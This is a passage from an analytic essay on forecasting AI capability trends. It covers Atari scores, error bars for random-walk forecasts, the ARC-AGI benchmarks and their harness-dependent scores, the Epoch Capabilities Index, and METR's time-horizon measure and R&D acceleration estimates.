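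These trends can't continue for long either. Dorner calculated that if one of the fastest continued, a simulated figure would learn to walk from a single observation within six and a half years. On Atari, halving DQN's 200 million training frames every 11 months leaves about 26,000 by December 2026. That is about seven minutes of play, while a single test game can last 30 minutes.

Learning speed nevertheless kept improving quickly for a while. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a successor called MEME. In the first twelve games in alphabetical order, from Alien to Boxing, Agent57 was above the human reference in three after a billion frames, while MEME was above it in all twelve after 200 million frames.

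Atari 100k limits play even further, to 100,000 steps (400,000 frames), a five-hundredth of the usual budget. The early gains came partly because researchers started to focus on learning from so little play. Dorner notes that two results that looked like large advances in 2019 came from the 2017 agent Rainbow with different settings. Updating the network more often for each frame made Rainbow more than ten times as efficient in its use of frames, but took up to 32 times as much computation per frame. Researchers can make a gain like that only once, so it is of little use for predicting the next few years. Agarwal and colleagues also found large differences between repeated runs on this benchmark. Atari 100k therefore gives forecasters a shorter and noisier record than the median did.

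### How quickly a forecast loses its value

Brundage wanted future forecasts to have error bars. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had already worked out how to calculate them for the costs of technologies. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is this year's value, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year, progress continues from the new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

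To forecast τ years ahead, take the latest value and add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks add up, which contributes τσ² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it averages only m noisy changes. Its variance is σ²/m, and since the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, this contributes τ²σ²/m. The total is

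σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With four past changes, the variance of the forecast error is σ²(1 + 1/4) = 1.25σ² one year ahead and σ²(10 + 100/4) = 35σ² ten years ahead. The variance is 28 times as large at ten years, so the typical error is about 5.3 times as large. Most of the uncertainty at one year comes from the next shock. Uncertainty about the true rate of progress contributes more than future shocks when the forecast covers more years than the record, and it accounts for most of the variance at ten years.

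Because y is a logarithm, an error in y makes the forecast wrong by a factor that depends on σ. The Atari record gives a rough estimate of σ. The best median at the end of each year from 2015 to 2019 was 172%, 190%, 434%, 1,921% and 2,041%. It grew by yearly factors of 1.10, 2.28, 4.42 and 1.06, or 86% a year on average, with σ at about 0.68. The table compares this with two of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, using m = 4 for all three.

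| Series | σ | Typical error, 1 year ahead | Typical error, 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of milk in the US | 0.02 | factor of 1.02 | factor of 1.13 |
| Cost of hard disk drives | 0.32 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 6.6 |
| Best median Atari score | 0.68 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 55 |

A forecast made at the end of 2019 would give a median of about 3,800% for the end of 2020, with a typical range of 1,800% to 8,100%. For the end of 2029, the median would be about 990,000%, with a typical range of 18,000% to 54,000,000%, which is so wide that it is almost useless for planning. Both ranges are still too narrow because σ is estimated from only four numbers. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which triples it when m is 4.

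Forecasting one year ahead is easy for milk and manageable for hard disks, but hard for Atari. Brundage gave an 80% chance that the 2017 figure would fall between 300 and 500%. With σ at 0.68, an 80% range around the same midpoint would run from about 150 to 1,000%. He couldn't have known this at the time, since the biggest surprise came in 2018, but his success owed more to luck than his stated confidence implied.

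Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies by making forecasts from each point in the past, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at that point. The errors grew with time about as the theory predicts, once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years. The rate of progress sometimes changed permanently, but not often enough to make forecasting useless. Faster-improving technologies were also noisier. Atari fits that pattern, though it is even noisier than their fitted line implies for its rate of improvement.

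The basic model assumes that the drift stays constant, that shocks are independent and normally distributed, and that the quantity can keep growing or shrinking exponentially. Atari breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. The drift depended on a roughly 190-fold increase in play, from 200 million frames per game to R2D2's 37.5 billion, and play could not keep growing at that pace. One new idea often led to several improvements in quick succession, so the shocks were not independent. They were not normally distributed either, because normal shocks would sometimes lower the score, and a best reported score can never fall. The time limit on test games caps the points an agent can collect, so scores cannot keep growing exponentially.

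The model also assumes that people keep trying to improve what it measures. That is reasonable for milk and hard disks, which have buyers every year. Only researchers had a reason to improve the median Atari score, and their interest moved elsewhere. Extending the trend from 2019 gives a central forecast of about 7,000% for the end of 2021, but in December of that year *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* still listed MuZero as the record holder.

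## The ARC-AGI tests: years near the floor, then rapid gains

The agents that produced the Atari trend had practised each game for weeks or years. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that earlier practice would help as little as possible. Scores on these tests have not risen steadily. On the first test, language models scored close to zero for years and then passed 75% in one step. On the newest, a multi-game benchmark released in March 2026, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in just over five months.

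### The first two tests

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, is a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a system can't solve them by remembering answers.

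From 2019 to 2024, companies improved language models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power, but this hardly raised their ARC-AGI scores. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. A straight line through those two scores gives about 6% for 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still called the result a "step-function increase" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

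The jump looks smaller if programs written specifically for these puzzles are included. The 2020 contest winner scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and by the end of the 2024 contest the best score was 55.5%. The best specialised system therefore gained about nine points a year while language models barely improved. o3 beat that system by 20 points, compared with 70 for earlier language models. Anyone forecasting progress in 2023 would have needed to specify which of the two series they were predicting.

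ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in the same format that take people about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. General models had already passed 85% by then. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026.

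The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of these gains came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, repeating this millions of times. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct colour codes for ARC-AGI puzzles, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the codes or named the test. The model's training data evidently included ARC-AGI material, though it's unclear how much this raised its score.

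### A stricter test than Atari

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games, and it removes most of what made Atari scores a weak measure of cross-domain learning. The player isn't given instructions, a goal or a running score, and has to find out what the actions do by trying them. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter.

The Foundation hired developers to make the games from scratch. The developers could use only ideas that people understand without schooling, such as objects that persist, simple geometry, gravity, and things that pursue goals. They had to leave out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. To check that two games were different enough, the Foundation looked for a single program that could play both. If that program was less than half the combined length of two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

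The 25 public games serve only as a demonstration. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private hidden games. It reaches these models over the internet, so there is a small risk that the games leak. It keeps the other 55 hidden games fully private for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When the Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the benchmark, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person could finish them all.

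### How the scoring works

Under the rules that the Foundation set out on 20 April 2026, four weeks after the launch, the credit for completing a level is

(human actions / agent actions)²

If four or five first-time testers finished the level, the human figure is the third-lowest number of actions among them. If that person took 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 earns (10/20)², or a quarter of the credit. An agent that takes 100 would earn 1%, but in practice the organisers stop an agent once it has used five times the typical human number of actions, to save money. Using fewer actions than the human earns a small bonus, which can make up for extra actions on another level but not for a level the agent never finished.

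Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, so the weights total 15. The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

| What the agent does in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes level 1 at the human pace | 6.7% |
| Finishes levels 1 to 3 with twice the human actions | 10% |
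| Finishes levels 1 to 3 at the human pace | 40% |
| Finishes all five levels with twice the human actions | 25% |
| Finishes all five levels at the human pace | 100% |

An agent could therefore master the opening level of every game and still score under 7%. Squaring the ratio also keeps slow players' scores near the bottom. Some of the early flat stretch comes from this scoring rule, because a system can get a good deal better at these games before its score rises much.

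A score of 100% is also well above an average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 81%

At the launch on 25 March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50%. The table shows the best reported score over time on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's own test conditions, which it now calls the Standard harness.

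| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.18 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | −2.47 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1.46 |

Scores did not seem to improve in the first weeks after ARC-AGI-3's launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models, both released in the spring, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, below the launch record. At the beginning of May, a forecaster using only the scores had no upward trend to extend.

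The game replays, which ARC Prize publishes with the model's reasoning, gave some other evidence of progress. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 treated what it saw as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated it as pictures. Opus 4.8 completed some early levels, but these are worth very little, and its score of 1.5% still looked like failure even though it was three times the old record. As late as July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% a "scandalous figure" for a model that was so good at mathematics and code, but eight weeks later the record was 62.7%.

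Specialised systems were again ahead of general models at first. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It explored by informed trial and error, with little understanding of what it was doing, but no general model scored as high on the full benchmark until Opus 5 in July 2026.

### What the July scores predicted

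Suppose a forecaster on 9 July 2026 had two records, 0.50% from March and 7.78% from that day, and wanted to predict the best score for 3 September. The first two dates are 106 days apart, and the target date is 56 days after the second. A straight line through the two scores rises 7.28 points in 106 days, so it rises about 3.8 points in the next 56 days and reaches 11.6%.

Nobody should expect a straight line to work here, though, because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. Scores on such a scale usually start slowly, rise quickly through the middle and level off near the top, which makes an S-shaped curve. Forecasters often straighten the curve by converting each score to log-odds. If p is the score as a fraction, the log-odds are

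ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, because p and 1 − p are equal. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, and 10% has −2.2. Moving from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, as does moving from 98% to 99%, while moving from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. If log-odds rise steadily, the score therefore rises slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in the middle. Item response theory uses the same S-shaped curve for an agent's chance of succeeding at a game.

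In log-odds, the record rose from −5.29 to −2.47 between March and July. Another 56 days at the same rate would add 1.49, bringing it to −0.98, or 27%. An exponential curve gives 33%. The standard-harness score for September was 62.7%, so all three forecasts were far too low.

Fifteen days later, the same forecaster would have had Opus 5's 30.16% to work with:

| Forecast for 3 September | From the March and 9 July scores | From the March and 24 July scores |
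|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12% | 40% |
| Exponential curve | 33% | 121% |
| Line in log-odds | 27% | 66% |

The log-odds forecast is now 66%, close to the actual score of 62.7%. But a single new score had moved the forecast from 27% to 66%, and a method that unstable would need very wide error bars. Extending the line to 9 November gives 96%, when the best score was 81.2%.

The forecast from 9 July also depends heavily on small differences between scores near zero. OpenAI's own model had scored 0.20% at the launch. Starting from that score instead of Opus 4.6's 0.50% raises the log-odds forecast from 27% to 38%, although the two models had done almost equally badly. A forecaster could also have used the score from June, which splits the record into a slow period and a faster one. Continuing at the slow rate gives 17% for September, and the fast rate gives 51%. The actual score was higher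 than all these forecasts.

The squared scoring rule was not the cause either. Taking the square root of each score roughly undoes the squaring, and extending a straight line through the square roots gives 15%.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores of 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same games. They differ because of the harness, particularly how much it let the model remember.

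OpenAI had raised the problem in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, like other reasoning models, reasons privately before each action. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from step to step, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

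ARC Prize answered that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, since a buyer wants to know what a model can do when run as its maker intends, while a forecaster wants conditions that stay the same from one model to the next.

In April the Foundation said that official scores would involve no harness and no tools, only the same short prompt for every model. By September ARC Prize was reporting results under two conditions. It describes the first, the Standard harness, as a minimal one that lets any model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the second, the Provider Adapter, as using the company's own way of managing memory. The table gives ARC Prize's results for Astra at four levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks), with costs rounded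 to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning per move helped a lot and saved money because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, it made almost no difference. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Extra reasoning probably matters less with the adapter because the model retains what it has already worked out, whereas with the Standard harness it has to work out the game again at every step.

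Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web admits its own first story did. About 37 of the 92 points between those scores come from switching harness, and the other 55 are the difference between the models under the Standard harness. With memory preserved, the gap is at least as large, since Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored over 98% on the harder hidden ones. Astra, the newer model, was therefore much better under either condition, so the harness can't account for the rise between July and September.

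A difference in memory may account for part of July's rise from Sol's 7.8% to Opus 5's 30.2%, which took fifteen days and is the steepest part of the record. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features available for Claude. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's result to strong logical reasoning. By the beginning of June, the organisers had also reworded the standard prompt to invite models more openly to carry notes forward, so conditions weren't perfectly constant even within the Standard series.

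The results ARC Prize released on 4 December show the same gap for other companies' models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with one and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%, so which company leads also depends on the harness.

### Harnesses that supply a method

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which makes a model write its theory of the game as a computer program. The model checks the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and then uses it to plan. With Schema and no change to their weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35%.

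Those figures probably overstate how much of the ability that appeared in September already existed in July. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and anyone designing a harness can study them. Zeng and colleagues also reran each game that scored below 80 with a second, stronger set-up and kept the better result. If the figures did carry over to the hidden games, most of the September ability would already have existed in July, but nobody had yet found how to bring it out.

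The ARC Prize Foundation had already found that a harness can help greatly on one game and not at all on another. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but the score on another stayed at 0%. For the same reason, the Foundation leaves public-set scores off its official leaderboard. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

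Better evidence comes from the 2026 contest, where systems had to play hidden games without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using an openly available language model on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train it on the test games and credits the score to many separate design choices.

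So a well-designed harness does help on games its designers have never seen, but it is harder to say whether to count that as the AI's ability. Chollet complained that the intelligence in chess programs lay in the programmers' work. That complaint partly applies to these entrants, who built their systems for this one kind of game, but it applies much less to a setting that merely lets a model keep its own reasoning.

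The Foundation had expected this blurring. In April it predicted significant progress on harnesses during 2026, and thought the most general ideas would end up in the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had. This was a forecast about methods, which Brundage had predicted badly, and it came true within months, although it gave no scores or dates.

The harness matters for forecasting scores, as computing power did for Ape-X. "The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in September" could mean 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, so a forecast that doesn't name the harness is ambiguous.

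### A broken trend or the middle of an S-curve?

A sceptic can cite this record to refute the claim that progress is steady. The best score was flat until May, and by September it had risen by more than half the scale. Extrapolation failed even eight weeks ahead, whereas Brundage forecast a year ahead. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 had likewise barely risen for four years before making one very large jump. Both tests use unfamiliar tasks, so they are arguably a better measure of general learning than the Atari scores, which rose fairly steadily.

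The reply is that smooth underlying progress would produce years of low scores and then rapid gains on any test scored from 0 to 100%. The organisers chose tasks that people could do and existing AI could not, and they rejected any level that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries, so AI scores had to start near zero. Atari games were not filtered this way, and their scores are not capped at 100%, so improvement showed from the start.

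The reply explains why the rise was steep, but the scores give little sign of smooth progress underneath. If the record followed a simple S-curve, its log-odds would rise at a constant rate. They rose by about 0.5 per 30 days from March to June, 1.9 from June to 24 July, 1.0 from then until September, and 0.4 from September to November. The fastest rate was more than four times the slowest. These six scores don't support a constant rate, but they come from only two companies, and new records arrive only when a company releases a model, so they can't establish much about the true shape.

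Knowing that scores would follow a perfect S-curve would have helped forecasters little in the spring. They would also have needed to know how steep the curve was and when it would reach its midpoint, and scores of 0.50% and 0.43% contain almost no information about either. Scores on the older tests didn't provide that information either. Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Opus 5 scored 90.4%, yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3. In November, ARC Prize listed a model called Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

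The earlier tests did give a rough guide to how long ARC-AGI-3 would last. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a general model passed 75%, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted fifteen months at most. In March 2026, someone could reasonably have guessed from this that ARC-AGI-3 would last no more than about a year. It lasted a little over five months with an adapter and less than eight under the Standard harness. The guess would have rested on only two tests and could not have predicted the score in any particular month, but it would have been closer than a line drawn through the first scores. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas, and its first scores will probably be close to zero again.

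## Do measures that combine many benchmarks follow steadier trends?

A single benchmark is useful for forecasting only while the best scores are well above zero and well below the maximum. Once scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish one system from another, the benchmark is saturated. An index that links many benchmarks can cover a longer period, because harder tests can still distinguish systems after the easier ones are saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

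The best score on this index has risen much more steadily than the ARC-AGI records. But in 2024 it began rising roughly twice as fast, and a trend line drawn just before then gave a poor forecast.

### How to link an old test to a new one

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

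score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the S-shaped curve that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied to Atari games, except that whole benchmarks replace single games and the slope replaces the discrimination parameter.

In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 2. The old test has a difficulty of 0 and the new one a difficulty of 2.

| Model | Ability | Score on old test | Score on new test |
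|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 3 | 99.8% | 88% |

Suppose that A took only the old test and D took only the new one. Their scores of 50% and 88% are not directly comparable. But B took both tests, and its log-odds were 2 on the old one and −2 on the new one. With a slope of 2, that difference of 4 means the new test is 2 units harder. The score of 88% therefore puts D at 3, three units above A. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs several models that took both tests.

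In this example, ability rises by one unit from each model to the next, but the score on the old test rises by 38 points, then 10, then 2. An index can be steadier than its benchmarks because it removes this effect.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Most of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding, knowledge or reasoning, but they also include ARC-AGI-1 and a set of games called BALROG. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume that ability rises steadily over time.

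The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 of Epoch AI's points.

### Ho and colleagues' forecast and its tests

The best ability score had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on Epoch AI's index. Ho and colleagues extended this trend three years and forecast 4.4 units, or roughly 192 points, for October 2028, compared with 2.65 units for GPT-5. The same trend gives about 166 points for November 2026, when the record was 174. The conversion from units to points is rough because Epoch AI keeps updating the data behind the index, but so far the forecast looks too low.

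The index was also tested with ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the scores and predicts them from the rest. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. A straight line with flat ends predicted scores as well as the S-curve did. When benchmarks were dropped at random, the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of trials.

Another check was for signs that companies train for particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that the big AI companies report than on those they don't. That difference is less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

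These results show that the index is consistent, but not that it can predict future progress, because the hidden scores came from the same period as the others. To test prediction, Ho and colleagues made a forecast as if it were the start of September 2024. Their trend line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had deliberately chosen an especially difficult date, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September, and every model that set a record after that October was a reasoning model.

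### When did progress speed up?

Ho and colleagues also wanted to detect such accelerations automatically. Their method fits a line with one bend to the record scores, estimates the date of the bend, and reports an acceleration if the line is at least twice as steep after the bend as before it. On simulated data in which every model's rate of progress doubled, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If one year in five contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, about 60% of the accelerations it reported would still be false.

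On the real data, the method put the bend in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Because that is just under the method's threshold of two, it would have missed the main acceleration in the record.

In index points, those rates are about 8 and 16 a year. Epoch AI reports almost the same rates from data going back to December 2021, with about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a later analysis of data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI reports 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models, the first of which dates from September 2024.

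The analyses differ partly because of how they divide the data. The later one sorts models by type and fits a separate line to each, so there can be a gap between the lines. On 12 September 2024, the line for ordinary models stood at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models at 137.3, so reasoning brought an immediate gain of almost 5 points as well as faster progress. The earlier analysis uses a single line that can bend but not jump, so it can fit that gain only by bending earlier or rising more steeply. This may be why the line bends in April, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

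The estimated early rate also depends on the starting date. The later analysis begins with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later the record was only 126.5, so the early trend starts out nearly flat. An analysis that goes back to 2021 also includes the climb to GPT-4, which raises the early rate, but Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date, on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon (how long a task AI can complete), a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted each curve to the early part of the record, tested how well the curve predicted the later part, and repeated this as the record grew.

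For the first three, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't show whether progress changed speed once or keeps getting faster. The two possibilities lead to similar forecasts for next year but very different ones for 2030. The comparison also favors the pair of lines, because nobody in early 2024 knew that reasoning models would need a separate line.

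WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate strongly emphasize programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may be weaker in work that is harder to check.

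### How well would a straight line have done?

Epoch AI publishes every record score and its date, so we can work out what a simple forecaster would have predicted. The forecasts in the table extend a straight line fitted to the records that existed on a given date.

| Date of forecast | Records used | Forecast for | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of September 2024 | five, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 August 2025 | 131 | 150.0 |
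| August 2025 | six, from o1-mini to GPT-5 | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| August 2025 | the same six | 9 June 2026 | 162.1 | 162.5 |
| August 2025 | the same six | 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 174 |

A forecast made in August 2025 would have been almost exactly right for ten months. One made in September 2024 would have been 19 points too low after eleven months, which is more than a year's progress even at the new rate. The September 2024 forecast is also fragile, because adding one weaker model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, released 18 days before GPT-4, makes the line much steeper and raises the prediction from 131 to about 140. Epoch AI has recalculated its scores over the years, so forecasters at the time would have had slightly different numbers, but that can't explain a miss this large.

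The failed forecast came just before a new training method changed the rate of progress, and the successful ones came afterwards. A forecaster in August 2025 could not tell from the scores whether another change was coming soon.

### The record of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra.

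Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives a score of about 167.9 for the day Fable 5.2 was released in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 6.1 points above the line. The line rises about 14.2 points a year, so it would not reach 174 until mid-April 2027, about five months after the release.

That is unusual but not extraordinary. Epoch AI also calculated a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. The upper limit of that range on 9 November was 173.9. Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of models better than GPT-4 by about a point on average, so Fable 5.2 may fall just inside or just outside the range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

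Before Astra, the record had also fallen behind the trend, staying at 162.5 from 9 June while the line rose to 165.0 by late August. Astra's 169 was then almost 4 points above the line on 3 September, when ARC Prize published its results for the model. Two records in a row above the trend are better evidence of acceleration than one, but a similar pattern could arise if companies released their biggest improvements in the autumn.

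### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a unit that is easier to understand. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, though the model itself may not work for two hours. Most of the tasks involve software.

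Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR finds the horizon by running each model about eight times on every task and fitting an S-curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the time humans need for the task. Suppose the curve gives a model a 90% chance on ten-minute tasks and a 10% chance on four-hour tasks. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon, where it crosses 50%, is the square root of 10 × 240, or about 49 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about this length in early 2025.

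METR's original analysis found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grown 3.3-fold each year. It also identified a possible change to a four-month doubling time in 2024, which would mean eightfold growth each year. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, and dated it to October 2024.

The time horizon and the index are closely related. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both measures, used about 60% of them to find a formula relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both measures show an acceleration in 2024, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent evidence because both depend on coding ability and mostly cover the same models.

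The time horizon can also saturate, so METR needs longer tasks as models improve. METR (2026) added long tasks when it revised the measure in January, and the estimates became more precise. The upper limit of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the other times. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

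By November, METR reported in the title of its quarterly update that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). This is a serious problem for forecasters, because faster progress leaves them less time to build and calibrate the harder tests they need.

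METR also investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

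The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this difference arose either because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

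The public index supports the lower figure. The best score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 22 points a year. This is roughly one and a half times the usual 14, but it overstates the acceleration because the period begins with a record below the trend line and ends with one well above it.

METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

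If METR is right, the trend broke again about a year after reasoning models had settled into steady progress. The public scores are consistent with another break but don't yet establish it.

### Is one number enough?

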